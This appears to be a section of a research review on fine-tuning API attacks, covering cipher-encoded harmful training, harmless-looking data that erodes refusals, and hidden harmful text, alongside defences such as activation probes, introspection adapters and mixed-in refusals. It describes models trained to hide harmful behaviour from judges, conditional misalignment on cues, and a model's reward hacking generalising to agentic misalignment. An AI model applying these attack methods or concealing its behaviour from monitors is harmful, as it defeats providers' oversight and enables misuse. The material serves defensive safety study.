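The attack needs a capable model. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not learn the cipher well enough to be useful and did little better than chance on an encoded multiple-choice test. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, a 2025 paper by Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, reports the same problem with Llama 3.1 8B, which reasoned too poorly in encoded text. The gap between plain and encoded performance was smaller in larger models, but even the 70B version could not write harmful answers in two ciphers that were more secure.

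GPT-4 was also less capable when working in encoded text. After learning the encoding, it scored 80.5% on the encoded test, which was better than Llama 2 70B in plain English but no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on harmful examples lowered the score slightly, and with a tenth as much training on the encoding, the score was only 67.2%. The judge checked whether each answer was harmful and on topic, not whether it was correct, so the 99.4% figure measures how often the model complied rather than how useful its answers were.

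These losses matter because the attack is worthwhile only if the model still outperforms open models when working in encoded text, and open models have improved a great deal since 2024.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) found that some newer models can communicate in an unfamiliar code without fine-tuning, while older ones produced gibberish.

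### Asking the fine-tuned model

The fine-tuned model can read the code even if the provider's filters can't, so Halawi and colleagues asked it to judge its own encoded answers. It flagged 99.2% of them as harmful, compared with the 4.2% flagged by ordinary GPT-4. They also gave it encoded answers from the model that had seen no harmful examples, and its verdicts agreed 95% of the time with those of ordinary GPT-4 reading the decoded text.

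But the attacker has trained the model that acts as judge, and an attacker who expects self-assessment could add examples that teach it to call encoded answers safe or to refuse to assess them. Halawi and colleagues warn that relying on the model could give a false sense of security. Their 99.2% figure comes from a model that nobody had trained to deceive a provider. A provider also could not easily check the verdicts, because it would need another way to read the answers, which would make the judge largely unnecessary.

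In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the provider more control over what the model reports. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each to have a known behaviour, then trained one small set of extra weights that made each copy describe its own behaviour. A provider can attach these weights to a customer's finished model and ask the model what it has learned.

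The team tested this on nine versions of Llama 3.3 70B that answered encoded harmful requests but behaved normally in plain English. A summarising step reduced each model's answers to five guesses about its hidden behaviour, which included the right one 57.8% of the time. The method caught seven of the nine models at least once in five runs, although the extra weights were trained without any encoded text. The models' answers mentioned their compliance with harmful requests but not the code.

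In a separate test on 56 models trained not to confess their hidden behaviour, an auditing agent with this tool identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best method. This suggests training a model not to confess doesn't always work. But the encoded-text test used only compromised models, so the 57.8% doesn't measure how often the method would wrongly flag an honest customer.

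### Reading the model's activations

A provider can also look inside the model instead of asking it questions. As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces activations, which are long lists of numbers representing what it has processed so far. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. A linear probe usually has the form

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for the last piece of the request, and w holds one weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. The function σ turns the total into a value p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the request is harmful. The provider blocks or reviews requests for which p is above a threshold.

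A probe can work on a model that no longer refuses if recognising harm and refusing are separate inside the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports this separation and finds that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its internal judgement of whether they are harmful. *HARC* (2026) found a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B, where the two signals differed most in the later layers.

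Youstra and colleagues tested whether this internal judgement still works when the request is encoded. They built the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) from many fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. Some versions had harmless purposes, such as general conversation or answering questions about proteins. Others had learned to answer harmful requests in one of seven ciphers. Some of these ciphers produce text that looks like gibberish, and others hide the message in readable English.

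The team trained the probe on four of the codes and held back three. Two of the held-out codes were variants of types in the training set, and the third came from a family the probe had not seen. The test requests were also new for each code. The team trained a single probe on activations from many fine-tuned models, so that a provider could apply it to a new customer's model without retraining the probe.

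They compared the probe with OpenAI's moderation tool, a 2024 Claude Sonnet model and the fine-tuned model judging itself. They instructed Claude and the fine-tuned model to watch for encoded content and included examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful encoded requests each monitor caught, and the last column shows its accuracy on the harmless fine-tunes. Ranges show the lowest and highest scores in a group.

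| Monitor | Four training codes | Held-out variant, gibberish | Held-out variant, readable English | Held-out family | Accuracy on harmless fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 65.9–99.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 45.8–100 | 100 | 80.7 | 100 | 83.0–99.7 |
| Fine-tuned model | 87.4–99.9 | 99.7 | 88.5 | 99.7 | 86.0–99.9 |
| Probe | 100 | 96.8 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.6–100 |

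The probe outperformed Claude mainly on codes that look like ordinary English. Claude missed about a fifth of the held-out requests of this kind, and more than half of those in a similar code from the training set. On gibberish, Claude caught everything and the probe did slightly worse. Claude probably didn't need to understand the gibberish, because its instructions told it to mark anything doubtful as unsafe.

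The paper's abstract reports a detection accuracy of over 99% for the probe, which matches the average across all seven codes. The average for the three held-out codes alone is 98.5%. The held-out family is also less novel than the label suggests, since the paper describes its code as a simple substitution cipher, the same general type as several of the training codes.

The false-alarm rate is less clear. Youstra and colleagues call it "low to moderate" and report that the probe outperformed the other monitors at every trade-off between detection and false alarms. The accuracy column doesn't measure false alarms directly, because the tests of harmless fine-tunes included some harmful requests, so an error could be either a false alarm or a miss.

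Small differences in these rates matter because a probe checks every request. If it misses 3.2% of harmful requests and its misses are independent, an attacker has about a 0.1% chance of getting two requests past it. But if it flags 0.4% of harmless requests, an honest customer who sends 10,000 will trigger about 40 false alarms. A provider would therefore need a rule for how many flags justify action against an account.

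### What the probe detects

Every encoded request in CIFR was harmful, because the team did not define harmless use of the compromised models. A probe that only recognised encoded text would therefore also have scored well. Such a probe would still stop the attack, but it would also flag honest customers who use encoded text, such as a publisher of cipher puzzles.

Some evidence suggests that the probe detects more than the presence of a code. When the team shifted the model's activations along the directions the probe relied on, this made the model comply with a plain-text request for hacking instructions that it had otherwise refused, while its answer to a harmless security question hardly changed. The directions therefore seem to be related to harm or refusal. Testing the probe on harmless encoded messages would be a more direct check.

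The information the probe uses is also spread across many directions in the activations. After fitting one probe, the team removed the direction it had used, fitted another to what was left, and repeated this 500 times. The probes stayed almost perfect for the first 100 directions and beat chance until about the 300th. An attacker who disguised one direction would leave many others for a second probe to use. But a provider relying on a single probe could miss harmful requests that show up only along other directions.

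A probe has some of the same weakness as self-assessment, because it reads the activations of a model that the attacker has trained. But the attacker has less control over activations than over answers, because fine-tuning examples specify only the answers. The attacker also can't see the activations or the probe's results unless the provider reveals them, but might still learn something from which requests the provider blocks. Youstra and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks or the attack by Davies and colleagues that uses only ordinary-looking answers.

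### Could a provider add encoded refusals?

If plain refusals don't protect against encoded requests, a provider could try adding refusals written in the attacker's code. It would first have to detect the code in the upload and then learn to write in it. Matching safety data to the customer's format, as Eiras and colleagues proposed, doesn't solve this problem. If the model that rewrites the safety data can't decode the upload, it can copy only the code's appearance, and the resulting examples might contain no harmful request. If the code looks like ordinary English, the model may not detect it.

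Decoding the attacker's text was a serious obstacle to writing encoded refusals in 2024, because GPT-4 could not decode either of the codes that Halawi and colleagues used, even with 25 examples. Egler and colleagues have since shown with an auditing agent that the obstacle is smaller, though the agent had more trouble with the code that resembles English. An audit with access to the data and both models cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning jobs. A provider could plausibly use such an agent to write refusals as well as to detect attacks.

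A provider would need to know more than the code, however. In the GPT-4 experiment, the requests in the refusal examples were encoded, and only the replies were in plain English. The model learned from these examples to refuse plain requests, yet it still answered almost every encoded request in the attack's format. Its refusals evidently depended on other features of the prompt. The provider's examples would therefore have to match those features too, which requires knowing how the attacker intends to phrase later requests.

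A provider that understood an upload this well could usually reject it. Encoded refusals would be more useful if the provider could train them into every model before any customer chose a code. A single simple family contains about 4 × 10²⁶ codes, too many to cover one at a time, so refusals trained in a few codes would have to carry over to the rest. The CIFR results give some reason to think they might. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar codes, but it did much better after one family of codes was added to its training, so a classifier can learn to recognise harm across codes. These studies did not test whether a model can learn to refuse across codes and keep refusing after a customer has trained it on harmful encoded examples.

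## Whether harmless-looking data can undo the provider's safety examples

Encoded text hides harmful content that a filter would otherwise catch. An attacker can also upload examples that contain no harmful content, or too little for a reviewer to notice. This can work because ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident, and an attacker can look for data that weakens them more.

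In principle, mixing in safety examples should work better against harmless-looking data than against encoded text. Harmless-looking data succeeds only if training on harmless prompts changes how the model answers harmful ones. The provider's examples directly train the model to refuse harmful requests, usually in the same plain language the attacker will use later, so a few may be enough to counter the attack.

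### How ordinary data erodes refusals

Qi and colleagues measured this accidental loss of safety in 2023 by fine-tuning models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Using the same strict measure as in their mixing tests, they found that one pass over Alpaca raised Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1%, and one pass over Dolly raised it from 0.6% to 12.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly.

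Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the subjects on which the models were least safe after fine-tuning, perhaps because the original safety training had covered them less well. If so, a provider could include more examples on those subjects in its safety data.

Adding refusals to the Alpaca job on GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 refusals, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Alpaca has about 50,000 examples, so even 1,000 refusals equal only about 2% of the customer's data. Still, increasing the refusals from 250 to 1,000 didn't lower the rate, which suggests that their number wasn't the main limit. The refusals were generic and not matched to Alpaca's format.

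Later studies differ on how serious accidental erosion is. Eiras and colleagues found that ordinary task data did little harm. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained two Llama 3 models and Qwen3 4B on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. On one list of harmful requests, the average harm score after training was between 1.00 and 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5, so almost nothing had changed. But they used far less data than Qi and colleagues.

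An and colleagues found more damage from an ordinary dataset of dialogue summaries. After fine-tuning on it, Llama 2 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B answered between 20.5% and 24.8% of harmful requests. In *No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning on HelpSteer, a public dataset, raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered from 8.7% to 47%. But OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about a tenth of HelpSteer, so that data wasn't entirely harmless.

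*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists another possible cause of the erosion, besides the drift back towards pretraining and the resemblance between a customer's data and the original safety data. Safety training may mainly affect the first words of an answer, or a small part of the model's weights.

### Estimating an example's influence on safety

An attacker, or a defender, can try to find the few harmless examples that do most of the damage. The usual method estimates how a small training step on one example, z, would change the model's loss on another, z′:

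ℓ(z′) before − ℓ(z′) after ≈ η · ⟨∇ℓ(z′), ∇ℓ(z)⟩

Here ℓ is the loss, η is the size of the step, and ∇ℓ is the gradient, a list with one number for each weight in the model. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. To measure influence on safety, a researcher uses a harmful request with a harmful answer as z′. If the result is positive, training on z makes that harmful answer more likely.

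Suppose a model had only two weights and the gradient for the harmful answer was (3, 1). If a mathematics example has gradient (2, −1), the dot product of the two gradients is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so training on the example would make the harmful answer more likely. If a recipe has gradient (1, −3), the dot product is 0, so training on it would have almost no effect on the harmful answer's likelihood.

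A fuller score also measures whether training on the example would make the model less likely to refuse. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that He, Xia and Henderson used such a score in 2024 to choose 100 harmless examples. Training Llama 2 7B on those examples raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. Many of the chosen examples were lists or mathematics questions.

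Reddy and colleagues used gradients defensively, to score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public dataset for training models to follow instructions. Scoring took about an hour on eight high-end processors. They then removed the 20% of examples that pushed models most strongly towards unsafe answers. An automated jailbreaking method succeeded up to 22% less often against Qwen, Llama and Olmo models trained on the remaining data, and the models largely kept their general abilities. The removed data included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories, which contain nothing a content filter would flag.

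The accuracy of gradient scores varies between models. Reddy and colleagues tested whether the scores could distinguish insecure code from similar secure code, using models already misaligned by training on insecure code. A randomly chosen insecure example had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model, but only 60.4% with a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%. A fine-tuning service would also find it hard to justify discarding a fifth of an honest customer's data.

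### Harmless examples that do unusual damage

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, searched Alpaca and Dolly for outliers, meaning examples that have an unusually large effect on the model's weights. They first removed openly harmful material and refusals from both datasets. Unlike He and colleagues, they didn't need a set of harmful examples for comparison.

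GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of the models' answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B averaged 1.18 before fine-tuning and 1.13 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples. Training on 100 outliers from Alpaca instead raised the average to 3.47, almost the same as training on openly harmful data (3.55). Outliers from Dolly raised it to 3.71. Training on the full datasets raised the average much less, to 1.38 for Alpaca and 1.61 for Dolly.

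Three content classifiers flagged none of the 100 outliers, although they flagged between 91 and 95 of 100 openly harmful examples. Most examples in the first selection had very short answers. Models trained on them complied with harmful requests but replied in a few words, which made the answers less useful to an attacker. Models trained on a selection that corrected for length gave more detailed harmful answers.

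A customer who uploads only 100 unusual examples might attract attention, so Guan and colleagues also tested a more realistic dataset of about 2,000 Dolly examples. When outliers made up 1% of it, the finished model was significantly more harmful than one trained only on randomly chosen examples. This should worry providers more than the 100-example result, because a reviewer would find it very hard to spot about 20 harmless examples in a normal-looking dataset.

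Further training on harmless data did not undo the damage. The team trained a model on 100 outliers and then on 2,000 clinical questions and answers. Its harm score was between 2.78 and 3.39, depending on the size of the training steps, while a model trained only on the clinical data scored 1.31. A provider therefore can't count on a customer's later legitimate fine-tuning jobs to restore a model's refusals. Training on examples of refusals may restore them, as it did in the repair experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

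Finding outliers requires access to a model's gradients, which a fine-tuning service doesn't reveal. But outliers chosen with Llama 2 7B also weakened other open models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 2 70B, so keeping the gradients secret protects only partially. All the tested models had open weights, and it is uncertain how well the effect would carry over to a commercial service with its own safeguards.

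### When a customer trains away false refusals

Wang and colleagues argue that a model needs much the same change to answer a harmless question it wrongly refuses as to answer a harmful one, because both mean replacing a refusal with an answer. If the change is general enough, it will affect harmful requests too.

The test used 1,000 harmless questions that the model was inclined to refuse, each paired with an ordinary helpful answer. The classifier Llama Guard flagged none of the examples. Training on them raised the average harm score to 2.82 for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.56 for Llama 3.2 3B and 2.08 for Qwen3 4B. Training on openly harmful data raised all three scores above 4.5.

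Training did more damage when the model had initially refused more of the questions. In four smaller datasets with identical answers, Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the questions. After training, its harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively.

However, a high initial refusal rate was not enough. The original Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of the questions in one dataset and 91% in another. It still refused 95% of harmful requests after training on the first dataset, but only 31% after training on the second. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a superficial feature of the first dataset, which let the model learn when to answer without changing its general tendency to refuse.

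This is the same kind of separation as in the toy case, but here it helps the defender. The attacker needs the model to treat harmless and harmful prompts alike, while refusals of harmful requests push the model to distinguish them. With the safety examples mixed in, the model might therefore learn to answer harmless questions while still refusing harmful ones. This is an inference from the proposed mechanism, not a measured result.

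Wang and colleagues found that diluting their data with ordinary examples had a limited effect. Adding up to 2,000 ordinary examples to the 1,000 harmless questions lowered the harm score from 2.47 to between 1.53 and 2.43. In all but one mixture, the model still refused no more than 21% of harmful requests.

A provider can't simply ban data of this kind. A hospital or a computer security firm may have good reason to train a model to stop refusing legitimate questions about drug doses or software flaws, and its data would resemble the attacker's.

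### The first words of an answer

Kazdan and colleagues found that several attacks with harmless-looking data work mainly by changing how an answer begins. They split the chance of a harmful answer into two parts:

P(harmful) = P(R) · P(harmful | R) + P(not R) · P(harmful | not R)

Here R means the answer opens with a refusal. The first product covers answers that open with a refusal but turn harmful, and the second covers answers that don't open with one.

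Even before any attack, Llama 3 8B's safety depended almost entirely on the opening words of its answers. It opened with a refusal in 90.7% of its answers to harmful requests. When the team forced it to begin with a refusal, 3.7% of its answers were harmful, compared with 87% when they forced it to begin in some other way.

The team then trained the model on a larger version of the 2023 attack by Qi and colleagues that taught models to put obedience first. Afterwards, only 17.3% of its answers opened with a refusal. The share of harmful answers hardly changed within either group, at 5% of those that opened with a refusal and 87.3% of the rest. Putting these values into the formula gives 0.173 × 0.05 + 0.827 × 0.873 = 0.73, which matches the 73% rate of harmful answers the team measured.

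If an attack changes little except the opening of each answer, the provider can replace that opening. Kazdan and colleagues tested a defence in which an aligned model, such as the original before fine-tuning, writes roughly the first sentence of each answer and the fine-tuned model writes the rest. Without the defence, two attacks that used harmless-looking data succeeded 37% to 79% of the time on three open models from 2024 or earlier. With it, the success rates fell to 10–17% on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, close to the level before fine-tuning, and to 21–27% on Mistral 7B.

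The same defence was much less effective against openly harmful training data, lowering Llama's rate only from 96% to 72%. Training on harmful answers evidently teaches a model to give harmful answers even after a refusal.

These results also suggest why a few added refusals can be so effective against harmless-looking data. A short refusal consists mostly of opening words, so training on it strengthens the part of the answer that these attacks weaken.

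Attacks that teach a model to use the wording of a refusal without actually refusing get past this defence, and one of them succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Safety data made of short stock refusals is vulnerable because it rewards the model for producing a few set phrases and gives it almost no practice in refusing after it has said them. A model could then reproduce the phrases, keep the safety loss low, and still help with the request. A test that searches answers for refusal phrases would miss this failure.

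A provider could use more varied refusals that stay safe throughout, not just in the first sentence, though the *DataRx* results suggest that making refusals longer isn't enough on its own.

The older attacks failed on OpenAI's service, so success on an open model doesn't guarantee success on a commercial one. After training on harmless-looking data, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.3% of harmful requests in one case and 6.0% in the other, compared with 8.6% for the original model. Kazdan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI moderated fine-tuned models more strictly. They also used only 1,000 examples on GPT-4o, compared with up to 5,000 on the open models, which may explain part of the difference.

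### Direct tests of mixing

Guan and colleagues tested several sources of safety data against their outliers. As few as five safety examples consistently made the finished model less harmful. Adding more of the refusals written by Bianchi and colleagues lowered the harm score further, but more examples from BeaverTails sometimes raised it slightly. Guan and colleagues think this is because many BeaverTails answers are neutral in tone and don't clearly refuse.

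The same difference appeared with Lisa, the method that alternates between customer data and safety data. With ordinary BeaverTails examples, Lisa could not easily remove the damage. With a version of BeaverTails that used refusals, it lowered the harm score to between 1.01 and 1.52, depending on how the training alternated. The original model scored 1.18. Clear refusals were therefore a good defence against these outliers, which were not designed to get round them.

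Qi and colleagues' earlier tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo allow a comparison between harmless-looking and openly harmful data. If each of the customer's examples counts as e refusals in the toy formula, compliance is eh/(eh + s). Fitting this to the results gives values of e between 0.15 and 0.33 for the ten harmless-looking obedience examples, and between 0.18 and 0.30 for the 100 openly harmful ones. By this measure, a harmless-looking example offset about as many refusals as a harmful one. The comparison is crude, since the two attacks also differed in the number of passes over the data.

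Xie, Song and Luo (2026), in *TrojanPraise*, went further by letting the attacker adapt to the safety examples mixed into the data. Fine-tuning on their harmless-looking dataset of 270 examples produced attack success rates of 90.2% on GPT-4o mini and 93.0% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4o. In a separate test, they added 10 or 20 refusals, equal to 3.7% or 7.4% of the customer's data, and found this an effective defence. When they adapted the attack to the refusals, the average success rate rose back to about 77.3%.

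This is the clearest evidence here that an adaptive attacker can use harmless-looking data to defeat mixing, but the safety set was very small and the refusals were generic. The test did not include matched safety data, so it doesn't show whether the stronger version of the defence would have worked. The provider also didn't respond to the adapted upload, whereas a real provider could have screened it again or chosen new refusals.

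Two of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. The paper counts an answer as a successful attack if it scores above 3 out of 5. In one comparison, it reports a success rate of 29.5% and an average score of 1.13 for Llama 2 7B trained on ordinary data. But if 29.5% of the answers score above 3 and the rest score at least 1, the average must be above 1.59. Although the error is in a baseline and not the mixing test, it is a reason to want another team to confirm the 77.3% figure.

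### Harmful text hidden in ordinary examples

Classifiers often miss harmful text hidden inside ordinary examples. An and colleagues designed a defence against this called Dual-Reference SFT (DR-SFT), which works during training. It adjusts how much the model learns from each token (a word or part of a word), rather than accepting or rejecting whole examples.

The defence uses two reference models. One is the aligned model before fine-tuning, and the other is a copy that the provider has deliberately trained to be harmful. Both estimate how likely each token in the customer's answer is. If the harmful copy finds a token much more likely than the aligned model does, the token probably belongs to a harmful answer. With the settings that An and colleagues used, the weight of each token in training comes to approximately

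w = min(1, 2a/(a + b))

where a is the probability from the aligned model and b the probability from the harmful copy. If the two agree, w is 1 and the model learns from the token as usual. If a is 0.01 and b is 0.19, w is 0.1, so the token has only a tenth of its normal effect.

The team tested the defence on datasets in which every example had harmful material hidden inside a mathematics problem or a dialogue summary. The table gives attack success rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

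| Model and ordinary task | No defence | Lisa | DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 42.2 | 22.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, dialogue summaries | 77.2 | 65.5 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 81.2 | 57.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, dialogue summaries | 83.3 | 62.7 | 40.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, mathematics | 91.5 | 72.8 | 42.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, dialogue summaries | 90.0 | 82.4 | 75.4 |

DR-SFT did better than Lisa in every case and only slightly reduced performance on the mathematics task. But it nearly eliminated the attack only for Llama 2 with mathematics. On the two newer models, at least a third of harmful requests still succeeded in each of these tests.

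Hiding harmful material in only 1% of the examples gave Qwen an attack success rate of 31.8%. Lisa lowered this to 28.7% and DR-SFT to 16.3%. Lisa's small effect suggests that safety data alone is a poor defence here, even when the harmful share is small.

Refusals in the training data could also conceal the attack. In another test, the attacker's dataset included refusals of plain harmful requests. Without a defence, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to only 1.8% of plain harmful requests, but to 85.5% of those that came with an ordinary mathematics question. Lisa lowered the 85.5% rate to 71.8%, and DR-SFT to 26.3%.

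The defence depends on how well the harmful copy represents the attacker's material, and An and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss kinds of harm absent from the copy's training. When the team fine-tuned on ordinary dialogue summaries with nothing hidden in them, DR-SFT lowered the attack success rate from 22.1% to 2.1% for Llama 2, from 20.5% to 14.2% for Qwen and from 24.8% to 13.6% for Gemma. Lisa lowered none of the three by more than about four points. DR-SFT's effect here is surprising, because the two reference models should mostly agree on harmless data and one would therefore expect the defence to do little.

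## Whether a model can learn to refuse only in the safety data's format

An attack can also work if the model learns the provider's refusals but applies them only to prompts in the safety data's format. The toy case did not show whether training would produce such a model. The best evidence that it can comes from experiments without an attacker.

### Bad behaviour that appears only on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether harmless data prevents emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025) on combinations of harmful and harmless data. Their main test was a set of eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They collected 100 answers to each, and GPT-4o judged which were misaligned. They asked the questions both in ordinary wording and with a cue, a feature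 that resembled the harmful training data.

The harmless data largely removed misalignment from the ordinary answers but not from the cued ones. The team calls this conditional misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains cues from the harmful training data. When a cue is present, the bad behaviour is as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on insecure code may respond to a coding cue with extreme views or dangerous advice unrelated to code.

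In the first of three designs, the harmful and harmless examples were nearly identical in form. All were recipes, but those for fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the total, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When a fishing or seafood theme was added to the questions, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a remark about being bored, 4.3% to a question about making money quickly and 1.4% to one about a dinner party. It matched the original model on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

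The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous. The design also made the cue easy to learn, since every fish recipe was poisonous. Safety data matched to the customer's topic would have included some safe fish recipes, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model would still have learned the cue with those in the training data.

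The second design is closer to a provider mixing its own data into a customer's job. In the harmful part, the model supplied insecure code without warning the user. The harmless part was ordinary chat with helpful answers. The cue was an instruction to format the answer as code. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers when the prompt included the cue.

| Insecure code as a share of the total | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
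|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3 | 31.2 |
| 90% | 25.0 | 43.3 |

Without the cue, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mix up to 90% insecure code. A small amount of chat was therefore enough to make the models look well behaved in an ordinary test. Removing the cued behaviour was much harder. Going from 90% to 20% insecure code raised the ratio of chat to code 36-fold, from 1:9 to 4:1, but lowered the cued rate by only 2.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o therefore came close to the toy case in which added data has no effect on the customer's prompts.

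The effect was still present when insecure code was only 5% of the mix. It also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, and with bad security advice in place of code. On some questions, misalignment didn't follow the average but peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share rose. The team trained extra models to confirm that this wasn't noise.

In the third design, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 trained first on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chat examples. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the coding cue was 0.41%, about ten times its rate without the cue. The original model's rate was zero. The misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions. If those two accounted for all of it, their average rate was about 1.6%.

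Dubiński and colleagues emphasise that conditional misalignment survived the later training, but the rate was only 0.41%, compared with 22.3% for GPT-4o after mixed training with 20% insecure code. The comparison is rough because the two designs used different amounts of data, but it suggests that safety training works better after the customer's fine-tuning job than during it. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, who repaired models with refusals after the harmful training had finished.

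The team's explanation is that harmful data teaches a model both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency to misbehave in contexts like the training data, and that harmless data counteracts the first more than the second. They still consider mixing useful because it reduces bad behaviour both overall and when a cue is present. In earlier work they cite, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to ordinary questions and 65% of the time in a coding context.

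### From helpful chat to refusals

These experiments differ in several ways from an attack on a provider that mixes in safety data. The added data was helpful answers, not refusals. The test counted misaligned answers to open questions, such as statements about ruling the world, and a model that occasionally gives such answers is of little use to an attacker. OpenAI also gave the researchers access to fine-tuning without its safety filters, which might have blocked the same data from an ordinary customer.

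An older experiment used real refusals. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B (2023) on school mathematics, with and without the 2,483 safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues had written. They then tested both versions on 400 direct requests for something harmful and 100 prompts that began like a school mathematics problem and ended with a harmful request. GPT-4 graded the answers, and only the worst grade counted as a successful attack.

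The team repeated the test with three versions of the template, the fixed text that surrounds every prompt. The results below are attack success rates, in percent, when training and testing used the same template.

| Template | Direct requests, no refusals added | Direct requests, refusals added | Maths-style requests, no refusals added | Maths-style requests, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
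| Minimal | 11.00 | 0.25 | 22 | 14 |
| General instructions | 46.42 | 1.25 | 41 | 13 |
| With a safety reminder | 15.75 | 2.50 | 38 | 12 |

The refusals prevented at least 84% of the harmful answers to direct requests, but only 36% to 68% of the harmful answers to requests written like the customer's mathematics problems. Before fine-tuning, the model had answered at most 4% of these maths-style requests. The refusals and the mathematics problems shared a template, so giving the two kinds of data the same outer format wasn't enough. Most of the refused requests in the safety data were single sentences, whereas the maths-style requests were as long as a mathematics problem and did not ask for harm directly.

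This is the most direct evidence that refusals can work better on prompts in their own format than on prompts in the customer's, but it is limited. The results with added refusals come from a single training run, and the 100 maths-style requests all asked for some version of a social media post encouraging dangerous behaviour. Because the customer's data was harmless, the experiment shows that refusals failed to prevent accidental damage on some prompts, but it doesn't show that an attacker could defeat them.

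More safety data may not solve the problem. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models on customer examples of behaviour that was appropriate in a research setting, and the models carried that behaviour over to a setting where privacy mattered. The study added 500 to 4,000 examples from a public safety collection, but misbehaviour in the privacy setting didn't fall steadily as the amount increased, and it remained high even when the safety data was four times as large as the customer's data.

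Dubiński and colleagues also point to a case from Anthropic's training. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on tasks to get high scores and become more broadly misaligned as a result. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The form of the safety training limited where it worked, although nobody had designed the data to confine good behaviour to chat.

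### What a deliberate attack would need

No published study appears to have tested an attack designed to make a model refuse only when requests match the format of the provider's safety data. In the closest experiments, the attacker writes the refusals as well as the harmful examples, as Halawi and colleagues did with encoded text. Li and colleagues describe backdoor attacks of this kind, in which the fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present.

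A fine-tuning customer has a harder task, because it has to guess what the provider's refusals look like. But the accidental cases suggest that the guess may not need to be precise. In the experiment with insecure code and chat, the model learned to distinguish the two even though the researchers hadn't adjusted the code to make it differ from the chat. The code and chat differed because they came from different sources, and most customers' data will differ from a generic set of refusals in a similar way.

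But an accidental split is not a reliable attack. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to prompts with the coding cue at most about a quarter of the time in the mixtures with 20% and 90% insecure code, and refusals in Lyu and colleagues' experiment kept the success rate of maths-style requests to 14% or less. An attacker would want a much higher rate and might achieve it by designing the data for that purpose, as happened with encoded text, but a provider that expects the attack can also design its refusals to prevent it.

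### Varying and matching the safety data

One defence, proposed by Eiras and colleagues, is to match refusals to the customer's format. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) tested the same idea with writing style. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 ordinary instructions that asked for either lists or poems, plus 50 safety examples, equal to 0.5% of the customer's data, and compared six styles for the safety examples. Only examples in the same style as the customer's data fully preserved the model's safety in both cases, and the difference was largest for poems.

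For lists, a varied set of safety examples and a set with the styling removed also lowered the attack success rate. So variety gives some protection when a provider can't match a format exactly, though matching gave more.

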